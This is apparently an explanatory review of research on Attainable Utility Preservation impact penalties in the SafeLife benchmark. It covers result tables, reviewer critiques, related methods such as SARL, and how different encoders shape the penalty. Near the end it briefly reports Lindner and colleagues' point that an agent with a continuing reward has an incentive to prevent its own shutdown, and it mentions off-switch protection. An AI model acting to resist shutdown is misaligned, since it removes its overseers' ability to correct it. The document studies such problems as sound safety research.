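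| Training levels | PPO | AUP, Z = 1 | AUP, Z = 4 | AUP, Z = 16 | AUP, Z = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 (31.4) | 2.19 (30.9) | 2.52 (32.1) | 2.91 (35.4) | 2.49 (25.6) |
| 16 | 4.45 (31.6) | 2.89 (25.3) | 3.41 (30.7) | 4.25 (28.1) | 3.95 (27.9) |
| 32 | 4.12 (33.5) | 3.01 (25.5) | 3.39 (27.7) | 3.93 (29.3) | 4.05 (26.9) |
| A new level every episode | 5.04 (32.1) | 3.93 (26.1) | 4.22 (30.7) | 3.95 (32.0) | 4.16 (29.5) |

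AUP had a lower side-effect score than PPO in all sixteen combinations, but sometimes only slightly. With 32 levels and 64 features, the difference was 2%.

A single latent feature gave the lowest side-effect score in every row. This pattern is more trustworthy than the size of any one difference, because all the agents in a row trained on the same curricula. Turner and colleagues had expected more features to work better, reasoning that they would make the reward easier to learn and the penalty therefore more sensible.

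Their explanation is that rewards with more features were harder to learn, as the learning curves in their appendix suggest. The agent had a million steps to learn the Q-values regardless of Z, so its estimates were presumably worse for larger Z, and the penalty depends on how accurate those estimates are.

A reviewer of Turner and colleagues objected that the experiment is impossible to interpret if a larger Z also means worse Q-values, because nobody can tell whether 64 features describe the board less usefully than one or the agent just needed more training. The objection is right. The sweep shows which Z worked best with a million steps of auxiliary training, and a different amount could change the order.

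In eleven of the twelve comparisons with Z = 1 in the table, the agent with more features caused more side effects but also earned more reward. A weaker penalty would have the same effect. If the Q-network has learned little, for example, it may give similar values to all actions, and then hardly any action incurs a penalty. The number of features can also change the size of the auxiliary reward, and with it the size of the penalty. So a single feature may reduce side effects just by making the penalty stricter, rather than by protecting green patterns better than sixteen features do.

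We can get around this by comparing agents that do equally well on one of the two measures. When every episode used a new level, the agents with 1 and 16 features had almost the same side-effect score (3.93 and 3.95), but the agent with 16 features earned more points (32.0, compared with 26.1). Sixteen features were clearly better in that setting, with 22% fewer side effects than PPO and almost as much reward.

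### More levels

AUP's advantage shrank as the number of levels grew. With one latent feature, it caused 52% as many side effects as PPO with 8 levels, 65% with 16, 73% with 32, and 78% with a new level every episode. Its reward also dropped from 98% of PPO's to between 76% and 81%.

In the submitted paper, Turner and colleagues blamed PPO for generalising poorly across levels. A reviewer was not convinced, because plain PPO did not get noticeably worse with more levels. In the published version, they suggest instead that a single number can't properly describe so many levels, which makes the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn.

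The table supports this explanation only in part. With 16 or more levels, every agent with several features earned more reward than the agent with one. But adding features never reduced side effects, as it should have if the single feature were the whole problem.

With 32 levels, each level also gets a quarter of the random exploration it gets with 8 and, if the agent divides its time evenly, a quarter of the auxiliary training. Turner and colleagues did not increase the training to compensate, so the sweep can't separate the effect of more varied levels from the effect of less exploration and training on each one.

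The last row of the table is the most relevant to practical use, since a deployed agent will rarely see only the eight situations it trained on. It is also the closest to the public SafeLife benchmark. According to Partnership on AI's benchmark page, *SafeLife*, an agent sees each training level only once, and its final score comes from playing 100 fixed levels ten times each. The page mentions that attainable utility has been applied to SafeLife but gives no score for it.

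### More auxiliary rewards

In the gridworlds, agents with more auxiliary rewards caused fewer side effects, and the Options level required about five. Turner and colleagues were surprised to find a different pattern in SafeLife:

| Auxiliary rewards | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

Using two auxiliary rewards made little difference. With four, the agent lost more than two thirds of its points and still caused almost as much damage as PPO. With eight, it had the lowest side-effect score, but only because it had practically stopped doing its task. An agent that stood still would have had a side-effect score of 0, so this one was still disturbing patterns without gaining anything from it.

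These results are weaker evidence about the value of using several auxiliary rewards than they seem. The sweep kept Z at its default of 1, where a new random weight only rescales the same reward. If the procedure was as Turner and colleagues describe it, the agent with eight auxiliary rewards had eight Q-networks all for the same goal.

With exact Q-values, these eight networks would give the same penalty as one, up to a constant factor, because the formula takes an average. The differences in the table must therefore come from that factor, from errors in the networks, or from chance. Errors could explain why the agent with eight rewards gave up. If the penalty uses a single network, its errors will happen to give some useful actions a Q-value close to the no-op's, and the agent can rely on those actions. Few actions will have Q-values close to the no-op's in all eight networks. This does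 not explain why four rewards led to so many side effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, a set of slides by Saxena and Crowley, describes a small project at Oregon State University with a different outcome. They worked on SafeLife's navigation task, in which the agent only has to reach the exit. Their auxiliary rewards came from a network with fixed random weights, and a single network learned the main task and the auxiliary ones together. Their lowest side-effect score was 2.86 with one auxiliary reward, 2.81 with two, and 2 with four or eight, compared with 5.17 for plain DQN.

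These are each agent's best scores, not averages, so luck may have played a large part. Still, they suggest that extra rewards need not be harmful. Saxena and Crowley also report that this agent converged within 100,000 steps, while their version of the two-stage AUP procedure took 2 million.

### Does it matter which reward the agent preserves?

Turner and colleagues attribute the success of a single auxiliary reward to the same correlation between goals as in the gridworlds. Destroying a pattern should set back most goals, so it probably also sets back the one that happened to be chosen. A reviewer of their paper found an earlier version of this argument unconvincing because it didn't separate variation in the agent's auxiliary reward from variation in the destructive action it takes. A reward might respond to most destructive actions but miss a particular one, or it might respond to hardly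 any.

The same reviewer proposed using the primary reward as the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues tried it, and the agent did no better than PPO on either points or side effects. They explain that changes in the attainable primary reward did not correlate with side effects. This makes sense because a green pattern can disappear without reducing the agent's ability to fill blue squares or remove red cells.

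This is the best evidence in the study that the choice of reward matters. If all rewards were affected equally when a pattern broke, the primary reward would have worked as well as the encoder's. One exception is consistent with the idea that *most* rewards are affected, but this exception was foreseeable, because a reward that ignores the green cells can protect them only by accident. An encoder is more likely to represent those cells, since it is trained to reconstruct the whole screen.

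It is harder to judge whether the encoder is needed. It did much better than the random projection on append-still-easy, which Turner and colleagues take as a hint that the encoder provides more structure. It also did better on prune-still-easy. The projection was only slightly worse on append-still, and on append-spawn it had 52% of PPO's side effects, compared with 39% for the encoder. But the two agents also differed in their penalty weight and probably in the size of their rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features. The experiments also didn't include an untrained encoder or a different kind of trained one.

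One reviewer also asked for comparisons with reachability and with the random rewards used in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues replied that SafeLife has too many states for either, and that another team had tried to train agents to preserve reachability and found even the append-still-easy task far too hard.

According to the meta-review of Turner and colleagues' paper, the reviewers agreed that the results were significant and new. The most enthusiastic of them still regarded the paper as a proof of concept, not a thorough evaluation of AUP against its competitors. That seems right, because the study establishes that a penalty based on one learned feature can reduce side effects in a large environment, but not what that feature represents or which of its properties matter.

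### SARL, a different approach to the same problem

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, train two agents side by side. A safe agent learns to minimise the changes that SafeLife reports at each step. A task agent learns to earn points, but its training objective includes an extra term that keeps it close to the safe agent:

loss = PPO loss + β · D(P_task, P_safe)

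P_task and P_safe are the probabilities that the two agents give to each action in the current state, D measures the distance between them, and β sets its weight. For example, if the safe agent would almost never destroy a cell in some position, the task agent is penalized for making that action likely. Miret and colleagues tried the Jensen-Shannon distance and a version of the Wasserstein distance.

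AUP learns its auxiliary Q-values without measuring side effects. SARL needs such a measurement, but only while training the safe agent, which Miret and colleagues then reuse on other tasks. For example, a safe agent trained on prune-still guided a task agent on append-dynamic, where the patterns move on their own.

Across four tasks, SARL mostly matched an agent that had the reported changes subtracted directly from its reward. The clearest difference was on prune-dynamic, where the SARL agents learned the task but the directly penalised agent never did, though it caused few side effects. Reused safe agents did about as well as newly trained ones on most tasks, but on append-dynamic the newly trained ones finished levels faster.

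The behavior that carries over between tasks may be fairly simple. A safe agent has no task of its own, so it can do well just by leaving cells alone, and this habit is useful in any SafeLife level.

This evidence doesn't show whether SARL or AUP works better. Miret and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary and did not run AUP. They tested their agents on 100 levels outside the training set, whereas Turner and colleagues used the training levels. Miret and colleagues also picked the best policy from each run by its episode length on those 100 levels, which somewhat inflates their results.

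### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a repeat of the SafeLife experiment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, reprints the results as a chapter, with the same open questions and no new runs. Turner and colleagues ran their experiments only once, so the two estimates for append-still-easy are the closest thing to a replication.

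*Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, by udeepam, provides public code for applying the method to Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The page lists commands for learning an auxiliary Q-function and then training an AUP agent on the game CoinRun, but it reports no results.

*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) also used SafeLife but did not test AUP. It compared PPO, DQN and a random agent on append-still levels of varying difficulty, after up to 30 million training steps. More capable agents did not always cause fewer side effects. The relationship between capability and side effects depended on the type of agent and on the level's size and complexity.

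Burden and colleagues also divide the side-effect score by the number of green cells in the level. Destroying a block of four green cells then scores 4/7 in a level with seven green cells and 4/70 in a level with seventy. Turner and colleagues don't make this correction in their sweep, so a score of 2 may mean heavy damage in a level with few green cells and light damage in one with many.

More recent work has reused the penalty without repeating the encoder experiment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent with a similar penalty, which averages the negative changes in several Q-values relative to doing nothing. This penalty ignores increases, like the decreases-only version of AUP that failed to protect the off-switch in the gridworlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original AUP: a designer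 has to compute the auxiliary Q-functions, has no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will violate that target.

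## What do other kinds of encoder capture, and what can a feature-based penalty miss?

An AUP penalty responds to damage only if the damage changes how much auxiliary reward the agent can still collect. With a learned reward, whether it does depends on what information the encoder keeps from the screen, which in turn depends on the encoder's training task. Turner and colleagues tried one trained encoder (the VAE) and a random projection. The predictions in this table are based on the encoders' training tasks, not on experiments with penalties.

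| Encoder | Training task | Damage a penalty should register | Damage it could miss or underrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Rebuild the screen | Changes to large areas | Changes to small objects |
| Random network | None | A little of everything | Whatever larger changes drown out |
| Inverse dynamics | Infer the action from two successive screens | Direct effects of the agent's actions | Delayed effects, and objects that don't reveal the action |
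| Transition distance | Judge how many steps separate two states | Changes that take many steps | Quick changes that nobody can undo |

### Large objects and small ones

Suppose a ceiling camera films the robot's flat. Sunlight on the floor changes 400 pixels by 0.3 each, and breaking the vase changes 4 pixels by 0.9 each. For simplicity, measure the VAE's reconstruction by squared error, and let the sun shine in half the images and the vase be broken in half. A decoder that doesn't know which condition holds does best by guessing halfway between the two, which leaves these errors:

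sunlight: 400 × 0.15² = 9

vase: 4 × 0.45² = 0.81

If a single latent feature can follow either the sunlight or the vase but not both, following the sunlight reduces the error more, by 92%. The auxiliary reward then doesn't depend on the vase. It doesn't penalize anything else either, because the robot can't affect the sun, so the reward is the same whether the robot acts or waits.

There is mixed evidence on whether encoders capture small objects. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained encoders on Atari games with a VAE objective and several others at once, then compared the decoder's images with the game. In Space Invaders, the decoder reproduced the movement of the enemy ships but seemed to leave out the player's ship. Brown and colleagues suspect that the encoder still held this information, because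 another training task needed it. In Breakout, breaking one brick often caused a small spike in the latent features.

A random network doesn't have to choose between the sunlight and the vase. Its weights keep the values they had at the start, and in the simplest case each feature is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the weights have mean zero and standard deviation σ, changing k pixels by δ typically moves the feature by

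σ · δ · √k.

This is 6σ for the sunlight and 1.8σ for the vase, about a third as much. With exact Q-values, the sunlight cancels out of the penalty and the vase remains, so a random feature would protect the vase better than the VAE's single feature. With learned Q-values, the sunlight makes the estimates noisier, and this advantage could disappear. Turner and colleagues' random projection mostly did worse than their encoder, but all its weights were positive, so that result doesn't settle whether a random feature would do better here.

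### Features that reveal the agent's action

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes an encoder φ that learns from the agent's own actions. One network has to infer the action a_t from the features before and after it, and another has to predict the later features from the earlier ones and the action:

L_inverse = −log p(a_t | φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

L_forward = ‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

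The second loss alone would be useless, because an encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every screen the same features. The first loss prevents this, and it does not train the encoder to represent the sunlight, which carries no information about what the robot did.

But this task may not require the encoder to represent the vase either. The robot's change of position shows which way it moved, and as Brown and colleagues point out, a network can solve the task by attending only to the agent's movement. An encoder that kept only this information would yield rewards like "robot in the hall" from the first example. Used alone, that reward penalized the robot by 1 both for stepping into the kitchen and for pushing through the passage and breaking the vase.

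SafeLife should suit these features better. Eight of its nine actions either move the agent or change a neighbouring cell, so the encoder has to represent the neighbouring cells to tell "destroy" from "do nothing". It doesn't need to represent the colour of the cells or any pattern out of the agent's reach. A penalty based on this encoder would probably register the cell that the agent destroys, but it might miss the collapse of the rest of the pattern a few steps later.

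Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, used the same two losses to reward impact instead of penalising it. Their agent receives an exploration bonus for changing its features:

R = ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N(s_{t+1})

N counts the agent's visits to the new state during the episode. Without it, the agent could earn the bonus forever by going back and forth between two very different states. Raileanu and Rocktäschel recorded the average bonus for each kind of action in a maze with doors, and compared it with two bonuses for surprise or novelty:

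| Bonus | Open a door | Move forward | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| Error in predicting the next features | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |
| Random network distillation | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

RIDE's reward for opening a door was 2.7 times its reward for moving forward, while the other two methods gave nearly the same reward for every action. Part of the gap may come from the visit count N, if the agent crosses the same squares repeatedly but opens each door once. Still, the result suggests that inverse-dynamics features capture objects the agent manipulates.

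These features don't identify damage, though. If a designer turned this bonus into a penalty, it would penalize the agent for opening a door that it could close a moment later. AUP with the same features would penalize this only slightly, because it compares what the agent can still attain rather than how far the features moved. But it would penalize an agent as much for permanently locking a dangerous room as for permanently locking a useful room with similar features. Raileanu and Rocktäschel call for algorithms that distinguish desirable from undesirable impact.

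### How many steps apart two states are

In *Auxiliary Reward Generation with Transition Distance Representation Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), the encoder learns to place states at distances that reflect the number of steps between them. For each state s in a recorded episode, the next 50 states count as near, and the 50 after those count as far. Training minimises

Σ_near ‖φ(s) − φ(s⁺)‖ + Σ_far max(1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s⁻)‖, 0).

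The first sum pulls near states together, and the second pushes far states apart until the distance between them is at least 1. The auxiliary reward is the negative distance to a goal state, multiplied by a weight, so the reward rises as the agent approaches the goal.

Li and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms and compared it with the same distance reward computed from other learned features, including a VAE's. The agent learned faster with transition-distance features on three of the four tasks compared. However, the weight on the auxiliary reward ranged from 0.0002 to 3 across their seven tasks, so the method needed a lot of tuning.

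A feature-based penalty might have trouble with irreversible changes, because the distance between two points in feature space is the same in both directions. Breaking a vase takes one step and restoring it is impossible, but the encoder has only one distance to represent both. It will tend to place "whole" and "broken" close together, since they occur within a few steps of each other in the recordings.

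AUP would correct some of this. Suppose the auxiliary goal is a state with the vase whole, and one step corresponds to a distance of 0.02. With γ = 0.97, a robot that steps away from the goal and comes straight back loses about 0.02 in total. A robot that breaks the vase stays 0.02 away forever and loses about 0.65, some 33 times as much. But a harmless move that takes the robot 35 steps from the goal loses even more if the robot has to stay there for just one time step.

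A directed measure would avoid the problem. Relative reachability, for example, counts steps only from the current state to other states. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) also mentions work on learning an "arrow of time", which uses the tendency of irreversible actions to increase disorder in the environment.

### Comparisons between kinds of features

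The widest comparison of encoders comes from research on exploration. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was the error of a network that predicted the next state's features. They compared raw pixels, random features, VAE features and inverse-dynamics features, and used the game's score only to evaluate the agents.

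Pixels did badly everywhere, and VAE features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features. Random and inverse-dynamics features differed little on the 48 Atari games, with inverse dynamics ahead in 55% of them. Both helped agents transfer from the first level of Super Mario Bros. to another level set in daylight, but only inverse-dynamics features helped them transfer to a level set at night.

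The poor result for the VAE may not apply to AUP. Burda and colleagues kept training the VAE while the agent explored, which changed the features and therefore the reward, and they describe this version as somewhat unstable. Turner and colleagues froze their encoder before using it, and *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021) did the same for curiosity. Curiosity also works less well when features contain unpredictable background changes, whereas the AUP penalty cancels out changes that the agent can't influence. The night level is more worrying for AUP, because a frozen random network might give a poor penalty as soon as the lighting changes.

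Brown and colleagues tested features in a setting closer to AUP's. Their reward is a weighted sum of 64 features, as in Turner and colleagues' work for Z > 1, but they infer the weights from ranked demonstrations instead of drawing them at random. They trained the encoder on the rankings alone, on four tasks that need no rankings (the VAE objective, inverse dynamics, forward dynamics and the time between two states), or on both. For each encoder, they trained one agent on the average of the plausible rewards and one on the most likely reward. The table shows the better agent's game score.

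| Game | Best demonstration | Rankings only | Four tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Trained without rankings, the encoder produced features that were good enough in Breakout and Seaquest but failed badly in Beam Rider and Enduro. Features learned without reference to a goal can evidently lack what matters for it. The table doesn't show which of the four tasks is best, because Brown and colleagues always used them together.

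AUP's encoder also trains without any information about goals, so it runs the same risk. But its reward only has to fall when the agent damages something people want, which is easier than matching what they want.

### Features chosen for unknown goals

AUP tries to keep the agent able to pursue goals that nobody has specified. One could therefore start from a probability distribution over possible rewards, a prior, and look for the features that serve it best. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, does this for agents that learn without a reward and have to act well as soon as they receive one. The agent summarises the new reward r by a few numbers, which for a single feature φ come to

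z = E[r(s)φ(s)] / E[φ(s)²],

and then follows the best policy for the reward z · φ(s). The best feature is the one that gives the highest average performance over rewards drawn from the prior.

One of Ollivier's priors gives every state an independent random reward, much like the random rewards in the AUP gridworlds. If the agent can reach every state and stay there, and γ is close to 1, the best single feature for this prior is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else. For example, with four rooms A, B, C and D, φ could be 1 in A, −1 in D and 0 in the others. Then z is positive if A has a higher reward than D, so the agent compares those two rooms and goes to the better one. A prior that favours smooth rewards only changes which two states have nonzero values.

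This feature would be nearly useless as an auxiliary reward for AUP. Its best policy is to stay in A, so the agent could lock B, C and D forever without any penalty. Ollivier also considers such features too narrow for general use and suggests mixing several priors, including ones that put all the reward in a single random state. It is unknown how much this would help. A better criterion for AUP might be how closely the penalty from a few features matches the average penalty over the whole prior. Unlike Ollivier's criterion, this would count the loss of B.

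### Many sparse features instead of one

A sparse autoencoder has more features than inputs, but training allows only a few to be active at a time. For an input x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec f + b,

where σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on active features, or imposes a fixed limit on how many can be active. Researchers mostly apply it to the internal activations of language models, where single features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

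*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these features as a training signal. A language model answers the same maths question several times, and a program checks each final answer. Standard methods give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit. SAEPO scores a token higher if its sparse features resemble those in the correct answers more than those in the wrong ones, and adds this score to the usual credit. The size of the scores varies from batch to batch, so SAEPO standardises them before adding them.

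A small Qwen model averaged 35.6% accuracy on six maths benchmarks with standard training, 36.5% when the comparison used the model's raw activations, and 38.7% when it used the sparse features. About two thirds of the lead over raw activations comes from a single benchmark, AMC, so this lead is not strong evidence that sparse features are better in general. A separate test, in which Zhao and colleagues edited reasoning steps, is more convincing. Introducing an error into a correct step lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and fixing an error raised it by 0.16.

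These features could help an impact penalty because a vase could have its own feature, whereas a single-number encoding might capture sunlight instead. A designer could also check before training whether any feature responds to the vase. But minimising reconstruction error still favours capturing large changes, and thousands of features would mean thousands of auxiliary rewards unless someone chose among them. In *SAEPO*, the answer checker provided the information about which features are good, but AUP has no comparable source of information for side effects.

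### Small details and effects a mile away

In an online discussion of the SafeLife results, a reader argued that AUP probably can't handle small changes with large consequences, because the autoencoder would drop the detail, the Q-values would hardly differ, and the penalty would be close to zero. For instance, one person's death in a world with many people might not register. Turner replied that he didn't understand the autoencoder well enough to make a prediction, except that in general, smaller changes in what an agent can attain are harder to detect.

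A feature-based penalty can miss important details that the encoder drops. But the penalty depends on future rewards, so a dropped detail can still count if it later affects something the encoder keeps. For example, flipping a small switch could register if the switch controls all the lights in a building. A person's death might register because that person would have later moved large objects, but nobody would want their protection to depend on this.

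Turner considered distance a bigger problem. If a robot that moves about freely has a large effect on something a mile away, the effect is unlikely to show up in any auxiliary Q-value, partly because the encoder receives only what is on the screen and partly because future rewards are discounted. At a metre per step, the robot would need about 1,600 steps to get there. With γ = 0.97, as in SafeLife, any reward it could collect there would be discounted to less than 10⁻²⁰ of its value. Raising γ to 0.999 would preserve about a fifth of the value, but Q-values over such long periods are much harder to learn.

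Another reader proposed simulating many steps of inaction after each option and comparing the encodings at the end, which could catch effects that start small and grow. AUP did something similar in the gridworlds, where it had a perfect model of each level. Lindner and colleagues see a drawback in assuming that the agent does nothing after its action. A robot that jumps would never plan its landing, so the penalty would treat every jump as a fall. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

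### Places that random exploration never reached

Burda and colleagues considered training their encoders in advance on random play, but warned that such data is biased towards the agent's starting point and won't generalise beyond it. For example, in one of Raileanu and Rocktäschel's ten-room mazes, an agent taking 200 random steps explored the whole first room but never reached the second, so an encoder trained on those screens would have no data from the other nine rooms.

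SafeLife is easier to explore randomly because its boards are only 26 squares wide. A random walk of n moves typically ends about √n squares from its start, so the roughly 5,600 random moves made in each default level could carry an unobstructed agent about 75 squares. In a larger world, getting 1,000 squares away would take about a million moves. Tasks that need a precise sequence of actions are even harder to complete by chance. With nine actions to choose from, a particular sequence of eight comes up about once in 43 million attempts.

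The encoder's training data can be a problem, as well as distance. A random agent will rarely complete a goal pattern, so the encoder may never see the boards that a skilled agent produces. Its output on those boards is unreliable, and the penalty could discourage the agent from finishing its task or fail to protect what is left. A designer could retrain the encoder on screens from the skilled agent, but that would change the auxiliary reward, and the agent would have to relearn its Q-values.

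### When doing nothing is dangerous

AUP treats inaction as safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing is likely to cause a crash. Suppose the car could collect a total auxiliary reward of 30 if it stayed on the road and 0 if it crashed. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so the penalty for steering is |30 − 0| = 30, while the penalty for doing nothing is zero. If λ is high enough, the agent does best by crashing.

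Better encoder features can't fix this, since they would only measure the difference more accurately. The designer needs a different action to compare against, such as staying in the lane at a steady speed. Lindner and colleagues note that writing such a safe policy takes time and expert knowledge and isn't always feasible. They consider it an open problem for any task that requires continuous control.

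### Chaotic worlds, harmless changes and the penalty weight

Lindner and colleagues also worry about environments where every action changes almost everything, as when a small movement eventually alters the weather. An impact penalty would then either stop the agent from acting or, with a lower λ, fail to distinguish damage from ordinary chaos. Coarser features help somewhat, but they still capture some chaotic effects, and an advanced agent may develop finer features of its own.

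This argument is strongest for penalties that compare two states directly. AUP compares expected total rewards, which average over random events, so two boards that differ in every detail can produce a small penalty if their expected totals are similar. This fits the results on append-spawn, where AUP did well and the penalty on changed cells failed. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of individual sequences of events, and a Q-value already does this in part.

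A harder problem is that impact can be good, bad or neutral. In one example, an AI system runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. Auxiliary rewards can express which changes matter, but then someone has to design them, which learning them from an encoder was meant to avoid. The AUP-style term in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is a compromise. It rewards a working off-switch, which is one effect that designers can name in advance.

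There is also no settled answer on when an agent should undo its own effects. An agent that opens a door should close it, but an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt shouldn't put it back. Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing both kinds of undoing and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete, which gives it a reason to leave the vase off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent with a continuing reward has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. They suggest using a causal model of the environment, where one exists, to protect only the consequences of the completed task.

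The choice of features also affects how easily a designer can find a good λ. In the flat, the robot took the kitchen route for a wide range of λ. Suppose a different encoder responded so strongly to harmless movement that this route's penalty rose from 1 to 9, while the penalty for pushing through the passage stayed at 11. The robot would then take the kitchen route only for λ between 0.5 and 1. If the kitchen route's penalty were 10, no λ would make the robot take it, because the robot would push through the passage up to λ = 0.91 and stay in the hall above that. A designer who started with a high λ and lowered it step by step, as Lindner and colleagues describe, would see the robot switch from doing nothing to breaking the vase.

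## Why can the rewards learned in two runs not be compared as numbers?

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues plot how much auxiliary reward the agent collected during its million steps of auxiliary training, with separate curves for different numbers of latent features. In the caption, they warn that this reward is "not comparable across trials" and that the slope of a curve indicates learning.

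They don't explain why. Every run trains a new encoder on its own random exploration, and two such encoders can differ in ways that range from harmless to fundamental:

| What differs | Example | Best policies for the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 point per living cell in one run, 0.1 points in the other | The same in an ongoing task |
| Direction or stretch | More reward for more living cells in one run, for fewer in the other | Different, sometimes opposite |
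| The feature itself | Living cells in one run, the position of a crate in the other | Unrelated |

All three follow from the VAE's training objective, the reconstruction term minus the KL term ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²).

### Different units

The reconstruction term doesn't depend on a feature's units. If the encoder doubles μ and σ, and the decoder halves its input, the rebuilt images stay the same. But the KL term changes with the units, and for an image with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is 0.82. Doubling both numbers raises it to 2.0 and halving both raises it to 1.04, so training settles on a unit in between.

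Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, solved this exactly for a linear VAE, whose encoder and decoder are each a single matrix. Suppose a latent feature follows a direction along which the training images have variance λ, and the decoder assumes noise of variance v in every pixel. At the optimum, the encoder's noise has variance σ² = v/λ, and it follows from their solution that the means μ have variance 1 − v/λ across the training images. The standard deviation of μ is then 0.95 for λ = 10v, 0.71 for λ = 2v and 0.30 for λ = 1.1v. SafeLife's continuous Bernoulli decoder has no separate noise setting, so these values don't carry over exactly, but the KL term is the same.

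The KL term therefore fixes the unit only relative to the exploration data. For a feature that matters a lot to the reconstruction, the average exploration screen gets a reward of about 0, and a screen one standard deviation above that average gets about 1. Suppose the feature in both runs is the number of living cells. If the exploration screens in the first run average 60 living cells, with a standard deviation of 10, a screen with 100 cells gets a reward of 4. If those in the second run average 90, with a standard deviation of 20, the same screen gets 0.5. An agent that keeps 100 cells alive for 100 steps collects 400 in the first run and 50 in the second.

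The random weight φ can change the unit again. If each run multiplies its single feature by a weight between 0 and 1, as the appendix describes, one weight is at least twice the other in half of all pairs of runs.

None of this changes the best policy in an ongoing task. But SafeLife levels have an exit, and if reaching it ends the episode, the best policy depends on the reward's zero point. The agent does best to leave early if its auxiliary reward is mostly negative and to stay if it is mostly positive.

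### Features that collapse

When λ is no larger than v, using the feature adds more to the KL term than it removes from the reconstruction error. The encoder then outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, and the decoder does not use the feature, which is called posterior collapse. With a single latent feature, a complete collapse would make the auxiliary reward the same on every screen, so no policy could increase it and no action would be penalized.

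Collapse is harder to notice when there are many features. Lucas and colleagues trained deep VAEs with 200 latent features on handwritten digits, and let training adjust the noise variance. Between 23% and 74% of the features collapsed, depending only on the variance's starting value. Turner and colleagues don't report how many of their features stayed active, so an encoder with Z = 64 may have supplied far fewer than 64 active features to the reward.

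### The same feature, reversed or unevenly stretched

Suppose one encoder outputs μ = 0.8 for a screen and another outputs μ = −0.8, with the sign flipped in the same way for every other screen. The KL term depends on μ only through μ², so it is the same for both. The noise is symmetric around zero, so a decoder that first multiplies its input by −1 rebuilds the same images with the same probabilities. The two encoders therefore have the same loss. If the starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, each sign comes up half the time.

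Used as an auxiliary reward, however, the reversed feature rewards the opposite goal. In the earlier green-block example, the screen without the block had the lowest reward, so the best policy left the block intact. With the signs reversed, the best policy destroys the block at once, and the AUP penalty for destroying it drops from 15.93 to 1.35.

Two runs can also agree on the direction of a feature and disagree on its spacing. The KL term pushes the latent values of the whole data set towards a normal distribution, in which 50% of values lie below 0, 84% below 1 and 98% below 2. If an encoder achieves this exactly, a screen's reward depends on its rank among the exploration screens:

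| Share of exploration screens with fewer living cells | Reward | Living cells, run A | Living cells, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 84% | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 98% | 2 | 80 | 110 |

Run B's exploration happened to include some very crowded boards, so its encoder compresses the upper part of the range. Suppose the agent can choose between a still pattern with 70 living cells and one that oscillates between 60 and 90. The still pattern earns 1 per step in both runs. If run A's scale continues at the same rate, the oscillating pattern alternately earns 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. In run B, a board with 90 cells is halfway between 70 and 110, so it earns 1.5 and the average is 0.75. The best policy therefore chooses the oscillating pattern in run A and the still one in run B, although both encoders put all the boards in the same order.

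### A different feature altogether

A single latent feature follows whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, and that depends on what happened during exploration. In the flat with the ceiling camera, following the sunlight removed an error of 9 and following the vase an error of 0.81. That assumed the sun shone in half of the images. If it shines in a share p of them, the error it accounts for is

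400 × 0.3² × p(1 − p) = 36p(1 − p).

If the robot explores during an overcast week, with sunshine in 1% of the images, this comes to 0.36, and the vase accounts for more. The same robot with the same network would get a reward based on sunlight from one week and a reward based on the vase from another, and no change of units can turn one into the other.

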